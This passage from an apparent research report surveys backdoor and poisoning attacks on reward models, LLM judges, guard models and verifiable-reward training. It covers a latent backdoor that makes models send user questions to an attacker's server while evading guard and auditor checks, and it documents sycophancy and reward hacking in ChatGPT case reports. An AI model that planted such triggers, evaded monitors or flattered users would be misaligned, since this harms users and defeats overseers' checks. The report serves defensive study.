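Tong and colleagues used their judges to evaluate finished models and did not train a policy with them. Whether a policy would learn the backdoor depends partly on where the trigger appears. If the trigger has to be in the response, the policy must first write it by chance, which might never happen with a rare word but could with a writing style.

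In another test, the judge gave the top score 60% of the time when the trigger was in the instruction and 67.5% when it was in the rubric. If the trigger is in the prompt, a judge that gives every response in a group the top score gives the policy no training signal under GRPO. A backdoor that reverses the judge's preferences, like the one in Rando and Tramèr's reward models, would be more dangerous because it still scores the responses differently and rewards the worse ones.

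Guard models have a similar weakness. After 10% of its training data was poisoned, a small Llama guard model labelled 82.9% of unsafe inputs as safe when the trigger was present, compared with 45.0% before poisoning. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 93%. Developers can use guard models in safety rewards, as the Qwen team did with its own. If the guard were poisoned, the reward could favour harmful responses to triggered prompts.

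Model merging worked much better here than in *GREAT*. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of two poisoned judges, one trained to score single responses and the other to compare pairs. The merged judge never gave the attacker's chatbot the top score, and the chatbot's average score fell from 4.90 to 1.62. Merging also raised the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean responses from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further training on clean data, without merging, reduced the share of top scores to 6.25% but left the average score at 2.79, well above the clean judge's 1.51.

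Some developers already merge judges to combine the two skills, so the defence takes little extra work. But the team tested it only against the rare word. Merging may weaken a link between one unusual word and a high score more easily than it would weaken the broader association with anger in *GREAT*.

Developers could also combine several reward models or judges in an ensemble, although none of the main experiments in these papers tests one against poisoning. A single poisoned model would distort the median score less than the average. If two clean models give a response 1.0 and 1.2 and a poisoned one gives it 9.0, the average is 3.7, which could still make the response look good, while the median is 1.2. The median fails once most of the models share the fault, which could happen if they were trained on the same public preference data.

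### Backdoors through verifiable rewards

A program that checks answers has no training data to poison, but the prompts used with it can still carry an attack. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or programming problems, without altering the checker. Each poisoned prompt combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, and its instructions ensured that a response refusing the request also failed to answer the problem. The checker checked only the answer, so it rewarded responses that complied and gave nothing to those that refused.

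The team tested five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on the three subjects. On average, the models responded harmfully to 14% of triggered requests before training and 69% after training with the poisoned prompts. They performed about as well on the subjects as they did with clean training, and were about as safe on requests without the trigger. The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the training set, since 200 had a similar effect in sets of different sizes.

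Longer reasoning did not help a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reject the trigger. The attack worked 83% of the time when the reasoning was under 500 tokens and 87% of the time when it was over 1,500.

The next table compares the success rate of this backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with that of a backdoor from 200 examples of imitation training. The rows with a defence come from a single benchmark, HarmBench.

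| Defence | Backdoor from imitation | Backdoor from verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| CleanGen | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| CROW | 23.5% | 61.0% |

CleanGen and CROW, two defences designed specifically for backdoors, worked fairly well against the backdoor trained by imitation but poorly against the one trained by reinforcement learning. RPO and Self-Reminder, two general jailbreak defences, did little against either. Guo and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes how the model selects its behaviour, whereas imitation creates a shallower link between the trigger and a response.

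They also compared verifiable rewards with RLHF and found RLHF harder to backdoor. Even when they poisoned both the reward model and the policy's training data, the signal was too weak to change the policy much. This contradicts the idea that replacing a reward model with a checker makes training safer from poisoning. However, the comparison may favour their attack because they designed it for verifiable rewards.

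The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which a person or a filter could notice more easily than a single word. A developer could also add a penalty for harmful content, so that complying with the request is no longer rewarded. But detecting harmful content usually takes a learned model, which an attacker could also try to poison.

### Backdoors that clean training strengthens

An attacker may not need to tamper with the reinforcement learning stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used imitation training to plant a behaviour that almost never appeared, and ordinary reinforcement learning then made it common. The behaviour was to send the user's question to a server the attacker controlled. The server returned correct answers, so responses that used it earned higher rewards than the model's own attempts.

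The team tested Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of responses. Qwen did not contact it during the first 144 training steps, but did so in nearly every response by step 300. Claude's rate reached about 98%. On questions from datasets not used in training, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude.

Qwen's accuracy on those outside questions rose from about 10% to 30%, at least partly because the server held the answers to the test questions. A developer could easily mistake the increase for successful training.

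A version with a trigger was harder to notice. Qwen contacted the server on about 30% of outside questions with the trigger and on none without it. Claude did so on about 73% with the trigger and about 7% without it.

The attacker could also use the server to teach the model lasting preferences. In one test, the server's replies to Qwen included a request to copy a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer. By the end of training, Qwen recommended that brand in 68% of answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%, and no longer needed to contact the server to do so. Claude recognised the request as advertising and refused to copy the recommendation, but kept sending questions to the server.

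These results fit the analysis by Shang and colleagues. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy sometimes does, and training failed to strengthen the backdoor when Lai and colleagues planted it more weakly. A rate of 0.2% was still enough in a long training run. The behaviour also has to earn a higher reward than the alternatives. These experiments rewarded correct answers, but a learned reward could have the same effect. If an attacker planted flattery in a starting model and the developer's reward model overrated flattery, clean RLHF might make flattery common.

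A planted behaviour can also survive when it has no effect on the reward. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) trained a backdoored model on 200 clean customer-service tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. The model got better at the tasks, and the backdoor still worked almost every time. The malicious action did not stop the model from finishing a task, so the reward did not penalise it.

Existing safety tools did not catch the server calls. Lai and colleagues ran the guard model Llama Guard on 409 responses from Claude's training. It flagged 13, none of which contained a server call. In another small sample, a language model used to look for suspicious behaviour flagged 22 responses, only one correctly. The calls looked like normal tool use, and neither method was designed to find them.

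A reviewer checking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have found them. The attack also requires the model to reach the server, so blocking or listing outside connections during training should stop it, although the team did not test this. That defence would not stop a planted behaviour that needs no outside connection.

### Comparing the rewards

The experiments below used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so their results cannot be used to rank the rewards by risk. Only Guo and colleagues compared RLHF directly with verifiable rewards.

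| Type of reward | What the attacker has to corrupt | Measured effect | Tested defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Preference data, or the checkpoint itself (untested) | Reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73% to 42.5% with 0.5% poisoned; the policy changed at 5% in Rando and Tramèr's tests and at 1% in those of Dutta and colleagues | None tested on the reward model |
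| DPO, no reward model | Preference pairs | Up to 30% success in Wu and colleagues' tests; 71.7% with 1% poisoned in *GREAT*, which also poisoned imitation training | Merging cut success from 75.8% to 53.2% in a model with 10% poisoned |
| Trained judge | The judge's training data or weights | Average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5 with 1% poisoned; no policy trained | Merging cut top scores from 93.8% to 0% with 10% poisoned |
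| Guard model | The guard's training data | Unsafe inputs labelled safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9% with 10% poisoned; no policy trained | None tested on the guard |
| Verifiable reward | About 200 training prompts | Harmful responses to triggered requests rose from 14% to 69% | Four defences cut success from 68.9% to between 56.5% and 61.5% in one model |
| Verifiable reward, with a backdoor planted earlier | Imitation data, plus a server the model can reach | Server calls rose from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on training prompts | Guard model found none; language-model auditor was right in 4.5% of its warnings |

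## Case reports: faulty rewards for style that reached users

OpenAI has twice traced odd behaviour in ChatGPT back to the reward that caused it. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot flatter its users, and from November of that year the company's models mentioned goblins more and more often. Unlike the faults that researchers planted in the poisoning experiments, both of these were accidental, and OpenAI's tests did not detect either one before it reached users.

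### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models against several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the chatbot's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company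 called this an early assessment, and added that the user feedback had probably amplified the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI did not say how much weight each signal had, so this example uses invented numbers to show how a new signal weakens an old one. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

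| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the last set of weights, training encourages the flattering reply, even though the primary signal still scores the candid one higher by the same margin as before.

OpenAI also did not say how it turned clicks into a reward. No user has rated the new responses the policy generates during training, so the company probably trained a network, perhaps a scalar reward model, to predict the ratings. Its data would have differed from ordinary preference data because a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one reply and cannot compare it with a more candid one.

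### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried it. The company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Flattery could therefore raise the update's score on the A/B test as well as on the new reward.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the people in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

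*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said users had preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, so the two accounts disagree about how clear the warning was.

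### The withdrawal and its limits

Users began complaining as soon as the update was out. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model had been fully released for only a few days, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation.

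The rollback may not have removed all of the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version, released in late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. If the March version was already sycophantic, the reward added in April cannot be the only cause.

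The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases span a much longer period than the few days of the April release, so they do not measure the harm it did.

Outside commentators went further than OpenAI in explaining the fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) calls it reward hacking and describes cuts to OpenAI's safety staff and testing the year before. That term fits if OpenAI meant the thumbs signal to measure whether an answer helped. If OpenAI meant it to measure only whether users liked the answer, the model may have done exactly what it was trained to do, and the mistake was choosing that reward. The cuts are a plausible reason for weak testing, but the brief shows only that they preceded the fault.

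The brief also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Part of the sycophancy may therefore have come from the instructions rather than from training. OpenAI has never published how much each cause contributed.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some users. Georgetown Law notes that the company had published no technical details of its fixes by the end of July 2025.

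### Goblins in ChatGPT

The second fault was harmless and much easier to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of it to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers and asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

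Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time the company looked for a cause. It found that they were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could select. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, mentions were about 78 times as common there as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt called for playful language, which could explain some of this without any fault in the reward. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with those words higher. The company had wanted to encourage a playful manner and had unintentionally rewarded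 creature metaphors.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt as in responses with it. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so an update made for one can change the other.

The habit could also spread by imitation, because developers often train a new model on an earlier model's responses. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5. It also found an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

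OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to talk about them.

A faulty reward can therefore affect the training data even after a developer deletes it. The same would apply to a corrupted reward-model checkpoint. Replacing the checkpoint would stop new faulty scores, but the developer would also have to find and remove training data that contains the responses earlier models learned to write from the old scores.

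### What OpenAI established about the goblins

The audit is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words, and the parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread beyond its original setting. OpenAI did not report training a model without the reward, which would have shown how much of the habit the reward caused. It also did not say what kind of reward it used. A scalar model, an LLM judge with a rubric or a trained generative model could each have had the same bias, so the episode is not evidence against scalar models in particular.

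OpenAI says it first measured the habit in November and retired the Nerdy personality in March, about four months later. The habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. OpenAI's dates contradict Lai and colleagues, who write in their work on latent backdoors that the reward signal went unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention, although OpenAI is the only source for what it knew internally. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* also reports that OpenAI had posted the prompt publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub when it released the code for Codex, so the prompt was not leaked.

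The title of the May 2026 essay *The Goblins Are the Paperclips* refers to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that pursues paperclip production to disastrous ends. The essay argues that narrow training pressure can spread to other behaviour without any superintelligence, because it needs only "reward signals and shared parameters". OpenAI's measurements support that claim, but they do not show a model pursuing a goal or resisting correction, as the machine does in the thought experiment. The essay also describes the fix as asking the model nicely to stop, which leaves out the deleted reward and the filtered data.

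### The difference between these accidents and an attack

Both accidents show that a modest bias in a reward for style can reach a very large number of users without making the model fail the usual tests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found something similar in the laboratory after deliberately giving an LLM judge a preference for certain words. The policy's reward kept climbing while its score from an unbiased judge stalled or fell, yet some of the affected models lost little on Arena-Hard.

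People could catch both faults by reading the responses because the behaviour was visible. An attacker would try to hide it behind a rare trigger. The Nerdy prompt worked somewhat like a trigger, but the goblins also began appearing in responses without it, which made them easier to notice. If they had stayed within the 2.5% of responses that used the prompt, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate. An attacker could not rely on a planted preference staying hidden either, although the backdoors in the poisoning experiments often stayed hidden.

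The GPT-4o case also suggests a way to attack a reward without altering any files. Anyone with an account can click thumbs-up, so a group with many accounts could try to push the signal towards praise for a company, for example. There is no sign that anyone did this in April 2025. The number of clicks needed is unknown and would depend on how OpenAI filters and weights them.

OpenAI built the thumbs signal from its own users' feedback and designed the Nerdy reward for its own product. Nothing in its accounts suggests that it used a downloaded reward model, so neither accident supports the idea that risk is concentrated in a few public reward-model checkpoints. The faults reached so many people because one company served the finished model to all of them.

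### The search for a poisoned public reward model

In late 2026, searches of the web and of research preprints found no reported case of an attacker publishing a poisoned reward model for others to train with. They did not cover the AI Incident Database or MITRE ATLAS, two public collections of AI system failures and attacks on AI systems.

Some poisoned models are publicly available, but researchers released them openly as test material. They include the reward models from Rando and Tramèr's experiments. *ToxScreen* (2026) adds about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing detection methods.

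The closest real incident involved training data. Banerjee and Aarne report in *AI Integrity* (2026) that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and that users could then get around the model's safety training. They cite an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes partly from the person who claims the attack. They do not suggest that the text affected a reward.

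Attackers have also targeted the sites that developers download from. The Next Web (2026) describes compromises of Hugging Face, where developers share model checkpoints, and of ClawHub, a collection of add-on skills for AI agents. These were conventional software attacks that spread malicious code. A reward model with corrupted preferences could contain no malicious code, and a malware scan would then miss it.

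The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none exist, because few people are able to look for them. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* described its research as groundwork for a practical scanner, which suggests that routine checks were not yet common. *ToxScreen* points out that someone inspecting a downloaded model often has neither its training data nor a clean version to compare it with.

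A poisoned reward model would be even harder to identify, because users would see only a chatbot with an odd preference, which its developer would have to trace back through training. OpenAI took months to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins, even though it had its own training records and a conspicuous word to search for.

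## How many developers depend on the same public checkpoints

A poisoned reward model could affect many chatbots only if many developers trained with it, or with something derived from it. People download a few public scalar reward models tens of thousands of times a month, but few released chatbots are known to have been trained with one. More developers depend on shared datasets and on general models such as Alibaba's Qwen3, and this dependence is harder to see.

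### The most downloaded reward models

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, developed the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which includes the checkpoint in Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four based on Llama and four on Qwen3. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

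The team chose those pairs in two stages. In the first, human annotators labelled some pairs, and language models labelled more, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it against the human labels, and looked for more pairs like those the model got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions more without new human labels.

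This work gives other developers a good reason to download a Skywork model instead of training their own. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the first reward model. Training on about 290,000 filtered pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The finished 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for that earlier model.

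Skywork trained seven of the eight models on the same 26 million preference pairs. It trained the eighth, which it recommends only for research, on those pairs and on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed. A developer who combined several Skywork models to reduce risk would therefore still depend on one set of preferences.

The main rivals are older. ArmoRM, from the research group RLHFlow, rates a response on several qualities, such as honesty and safety, and a small second network sets how much each one counts for a given prompt. LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* describes a similar model that also estimates how uncertain its ratings are. FsfairX is another scalar model. The table also includes two generative reward models for comparison, one from a group called Reward Reasoning Models and the other SKYLENAGE-AI's *SkyJM Gen 9B*. The counts are monthly downloads from Hugging Face,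 taken on different dates.

| Reward model | Publisher | Type | Monthly downloads | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | LxzGordon | Scalar | 62,006 | July 2026 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork | Scalar | 50,979 | January 2026 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | RLHFlow | Scalar | 13,500 | December 2024 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Skywork | Scalar | 7,998 | February 2026 |
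| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | FsfairX | Scalar | 2,110 | May 2026 |
| RRM-32B | Reward Reasoning Models | Generative | 151 | April 2026 |
| SkyJM Gen 9B | SKYLENAGE-AI | Generative | 47 | June 2026 |

The two generative models have very few downloads, but many developers get generative rewards by prompting or further training a general model instead of downloading a finished judge.

### Why downloads overstate use in production

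A download count measures requests for files, so one team can account for thousands of downloads. If an automated test loads a reward model on a fresh machine 50 times a day, it adds 1,500 downloads a month without training anything.

Software also downloads these models for people who may only be experimenting. CAMEL-AI's *SkyworkRewardModel* page documents a component that fetches a Skywork model from Hugging Face. SGLang's *Reward Models*, part of the manual for a program that runs language models, uses a first-generation Skywork model as its Llama example. Anyone who tries the example adds to the download count.

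Old models can keep high download counts long after better ones appear. In January 2025, Hugging Face still showed 18,400 downloads for a reward model that the volunteer project OpenAssistant had last updated in February 2023. Download counts are also a poor measure of a model's importance. The Qwen3-based checkpoint that Amazon used had less than a sixth of the downloads of the Llama-based checkpoint in the same series.

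Skywork (2025) announced that people had downloaded its first-generation models and datasets more than 750,000 times in nine months. That figure combines models with datasets and doesn't measure how people used them.

Hugging Face's download count can also understate serious use. A company can download a checkpoint once and use its own copy for years, and the count excludes downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese site where Skywork also distributes its models.

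### Research comparisons and released chat models

A better measure of dependence is the number of developers who say they trained a chat model with one of these checkpoints. Most documented uses are in research, where Skywork and ArmoRM are standard points of comparison.

At least six studies used one or both of the checkpoints in experiments: those by Yin and colleagues and by the Meta team, *RUBRIC-ARROW*, *Writing-Zero*, *RIGHTDIFF*, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces another generative reward model. A poisoned checkpoint could distort these studies' results, but it would not affect the public unless someone released the policies trained with it.

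Only three released chat models clearly or probably took their preferences from one of the two families.

| Released chat model | Public reward model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Amazon's published recipe |
| llama-3.1-8b-instruct-armorm-iter1 | Probably ArmoRM | Names of the model and its dataset |
| armo_rm_iter_dpo_iter3 | Probably ArmoRM | Name of the model |

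The second is *simonycl/llama-3.1-8b-instruct-armorm-iter1*, a version of Llama from a Hugging Face user. According to its page, it was trained on a version of the public UltraFeedback dataset, and that version's name indicates that a reward model had annotated it. The third appears in Protect AI's security report *1231czx / armo_rm_iter_dpo_iter3*, and the model's name suggests several rounds of DPO with ArmoRM choosing the pairs. Neither is evidence of use by a company with many customers.

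The three known uses, one company recipe and two small fine-tuned models, are a minimum. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and many of their pages do not describe the reward. Companies that keep their models private may also use a public reward model without reporting it. Still, three is far fewer than 50,000 downloads a month would suggest.

### Different names, shared parts

Reward models with different names and publishers often share a base model or training data. In July 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench used Skywork's first-generation reward model as a base, directly or indirectly, or learned from very similar data. They took this as a sign that open reward models had made little progress since Skywork released that model in September 2024.

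This happened quickly. The October 2024 leaderboard that Skywork reproduces on its first-generation model page has 12 entries, five of them from Skywork. LxzGordon built a sixth, URM, on a Skywork model. At least half the entries were therefore Skywork models or built on one, within about a month of those models' release.

LxzGordon built URM from Skywork's network by adding new output layers and training the last of them with the rest of the network frozen. If Skywork's network had contained a backdoor, URM might have inherited it, as in the world-model experiment.

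The leading models were more varied on RewardBench 2. Of the 12 that Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared with their new ones, three were from Skywork, a fourth was URM, and three others were general models from Anthropic and Google. The harder benchmark may have favoured different designs, so this variety does not prove that dependence on Skywork had fallen.

Qwen was the most common shared base for published generative reward models by late 2026. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared their two models, both built on Qwen3, with eight other generative reward models, six of which have Qwen in their names. The six scalar models in the same comparison come from several base families, including Llama, Gemma and InternLM. The researchers may have chosen Qwen-based rivals to make the comparison fair, so the list can't be treated as a representative sample.

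### Preferences passed on through datasets

A developer can also pick up a reward model's preferences without loading it, because dataset makers use reward models to decide which pairs to keep. Skywork made its first preference dataset, with about 80,000 pairs, partly from Magpie, a large synthetic collection that came with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Skywork selected the Magpie pairs with the highest scores in each category.

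To select safety data, Skywork trained a reward model on its other sources and used it to score response pairs from WildGuard, a public dataset. Skywork kept only the pairs in which this model scored the preferred response higher. This improved the final model's safety accuracy while largely preserving its other scores.

Filtering can shift the preferences in a dataset even when it changes no labels. Suppose people chose the longer response in 50 pairs and the shorter one in another 50. If a reward model biased towards length keeps 45 of the first group and 30 of the second, people chose the longer response in 45 of the remaining 75 pairs, or 60%. A model trained on those pairs would learn to favour length.

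The same filter could also remove some poisoned pairs, since a crudely reversed label would usually disagree with the reward model. For its second generation, Skywork trained a separate reward model only on pairs that people had checked. One filter kept a pair only if the label agreed with both that model and either a group of language models or the team's best reward model. About five million pairs passed. This filtering protects against random errors better than against a bias that all the models share.

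These datasets link reward models that seem unrelated. ArmoRM helped to choose Skywork's 80,000 pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a corrected version of those pairs to start their second-generation data, and Amazon used one of the resulting models in Rufus-Air. The link is probably weak, because annotators checked the starting data and the final dataset was more than 300 times as large. But someone looking for ArmoRM in Amazon's recipe would not have found the link.

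Generative reward models can be trained on the same data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues took some of their training pairs from Skywork's set of 80,000, so ArmoRM may have influenced their model, which has no scalar reward component.

An accidental fault has already spread in this way. Skywork found that 4,957 of its original pairs, drawn from part of Magpie, overlapped heavily with prompts in RewardBench, which could inflate scores on that benchmark. Skywork removed them and released a corrected dataset, but URM had already used the original. Nearly two years later, people were still downloading URM more than 60,000 times a month. The overlap probably did little harm to users, but it shows that correcting a dataset leaves the models already trained on it unchanged.

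### Qwen models as judges and teachers

Replacing a scalar model with a judge may only change which public model a developer depends on. In Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues used Qwen models much more widely than the Skywork checkpoint, relying on them directly or indirectly in five of the eight stages.

| Stage of Rufus-Air | Role of a Qwen model |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Wrote some of the example responses in the public datasets |
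| Instruction following | Expanded the instructions, wrote the programs that check them, and probably judged the rest |
| General tool use | Helped to decide which tasks were solvable |
| Web search | Judged the answers |
| RLHF | Provided the base for the Skywork reward model |

The team chose Qwen3-32B to judge the search answers because the judge had to score 512 attempts at every training step, which would have been expensive with a larger model. It evaluated the finished model with a stronger, independent judge, which could reveal a fault found only in Qwen3-32B but not one that both judges shared.

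Chen, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen models at even more stages. They gathered about 109,000 preference pairs, had Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large general model, write a structured evaluation of each, and kept only the pairs in which its verdict matched the existing label. They built their reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and used another copy of Qwen3-4B to check the reward models' judgments on individual criteria during training. For testing, they used Qwen3.5-Plus to organise people's written feedback into reference answers. A preference shared by all these models could pass every step, though the human feedback would provide some protection.

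NVIDIA and *RUBRIC-ARROW* also built their judges from Qwen models. In February 2026, Skywork's page for its Qwen3-based checkpoint showed 976 models fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, most of them presumably unrelated to reward modeling.

These developers do not all depend on the same file, because Qwen3 comes in many sizes. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint on Hugging Face would not change the 32-billion-parameter one. To affect the whole family, an attacker would have to corrupt data or software that Alibaba used for all the models. That would be much harder than publishing a bad reward model, but it would reach many more developers.

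Closed models can be shared dependencies too. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled the examples that *RUBRIC-ARROW* used for its initial training, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the evaluations that SKYLENAGE-AI used to train its judge. A developer who uses a closed model this way cannot inspect its weights, and may not have access to the same version later to investigate a problem.

### An illustrative estimate of exposure

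The number of users is only one part of the risk. A rough estimate of exposure also has to include how much training the shared component rewards and whether a fault would last:

exposure = share of developers using the component × share of their training that it rewards × chance that a fault survives later stages

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the formula works. Only the first two numbers for the scalar checkpoint have any basis in the published recipes, because one of the nine recipes clearly used a public scalar model in one of its eight stages. Nobody has measured the third number for a downloaded reward model.

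| Shared component | Share of developers | Share of training | Chance of survival | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public scalar checkpoint | 10% | 12.5% | 50% | 0.6% |
| One dataset filtered by a reward model | 30% | 12.5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| One popular general model used as a judge | 30% | 25% | 50% | 3.8% |

With these numbers, the judge creates about six times as much exposure as the scalar checkpoint. The scalar checkpoint would match the judge only if 60% of developers used it. A fault in the dataset is unlikely to survive because it must first pass into a new reward model and then into a policy. Adding the three exposures could count the same developer more than once, since one developer may depend on all three.

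The result depends heavily on which behaviour is at risk. A reward model used in only one of eight stages may still provide nearly all the training against harmful answers, as in Rufus-Air. If that stage comes last, no later training can remove the fault. For harmlessness alone, the scalar checkpoint's exposure could then be as high as 10% (10% × 100% × 100%), compared with 3.8% for the judge.

The formula also counts every developer equally. If a company with 500 million users trains its own reward model, a public checkpoint may affect a tenth of developers but far fewer than a tenth of users. Exposure estimates how far a fault in the component would spread, not the probability of an attack.

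### What hub security scans cover

Hugging Face shows the results of security scans by two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, report that Protect AI had carried out four million scans of 1.4 million model repositories by April 2025. They describe three kinds of threat in its database:

- Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run hidden code when someone opens the model.
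- An attacker can add operations to a model's architecture that change its output when a trigger appears.
- A model can contain unsafe operations that run while it is in use.

A reward model that has learned bad preferences fits none of these, because the fault is spread across billions of normal-looking weights. The "Safe" label beside each file in Skywork's repository therefore does not show whether the model prefers good answers.

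Scans also miss some software attacks. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attackers hid pickle code from existing scanners, and other work on configuration files that run code even when the model itself is unchanged.

Developers also use models that scanners have flagged. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in at least one project. These models appeared in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 repositories, and developers had made 419 other models from them. One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories.

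The team then analysed 1,156 Python files for common ways of loading these models. None of the patterns it found included a check on where a model had come from, and many developers relied on default settings or switched protections off. The search could have missed rare checks, and the study did not look at reward models in particular. But the findings give little reason to expect developers to inspect a reward model carefully before using it.

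### Checking where a checkpoint came from

A developer can still make several useful checks before training with a public reward model. Each one answers a narrow question.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's account | That the file comes from the intended source | That the publisher is honest, or that nobody has stolen the account |
| File checksum | That the copy matches the published file | That the published file is sound |
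| Signature on a change | Which account or service signed the change | What the training data contained |
| Listed base model and datasets | The history that the publisher declares | Undeclared models or data |
| Scores on a published example | That the model loads and runs properly | That it behaves the same way when a trigger appears |

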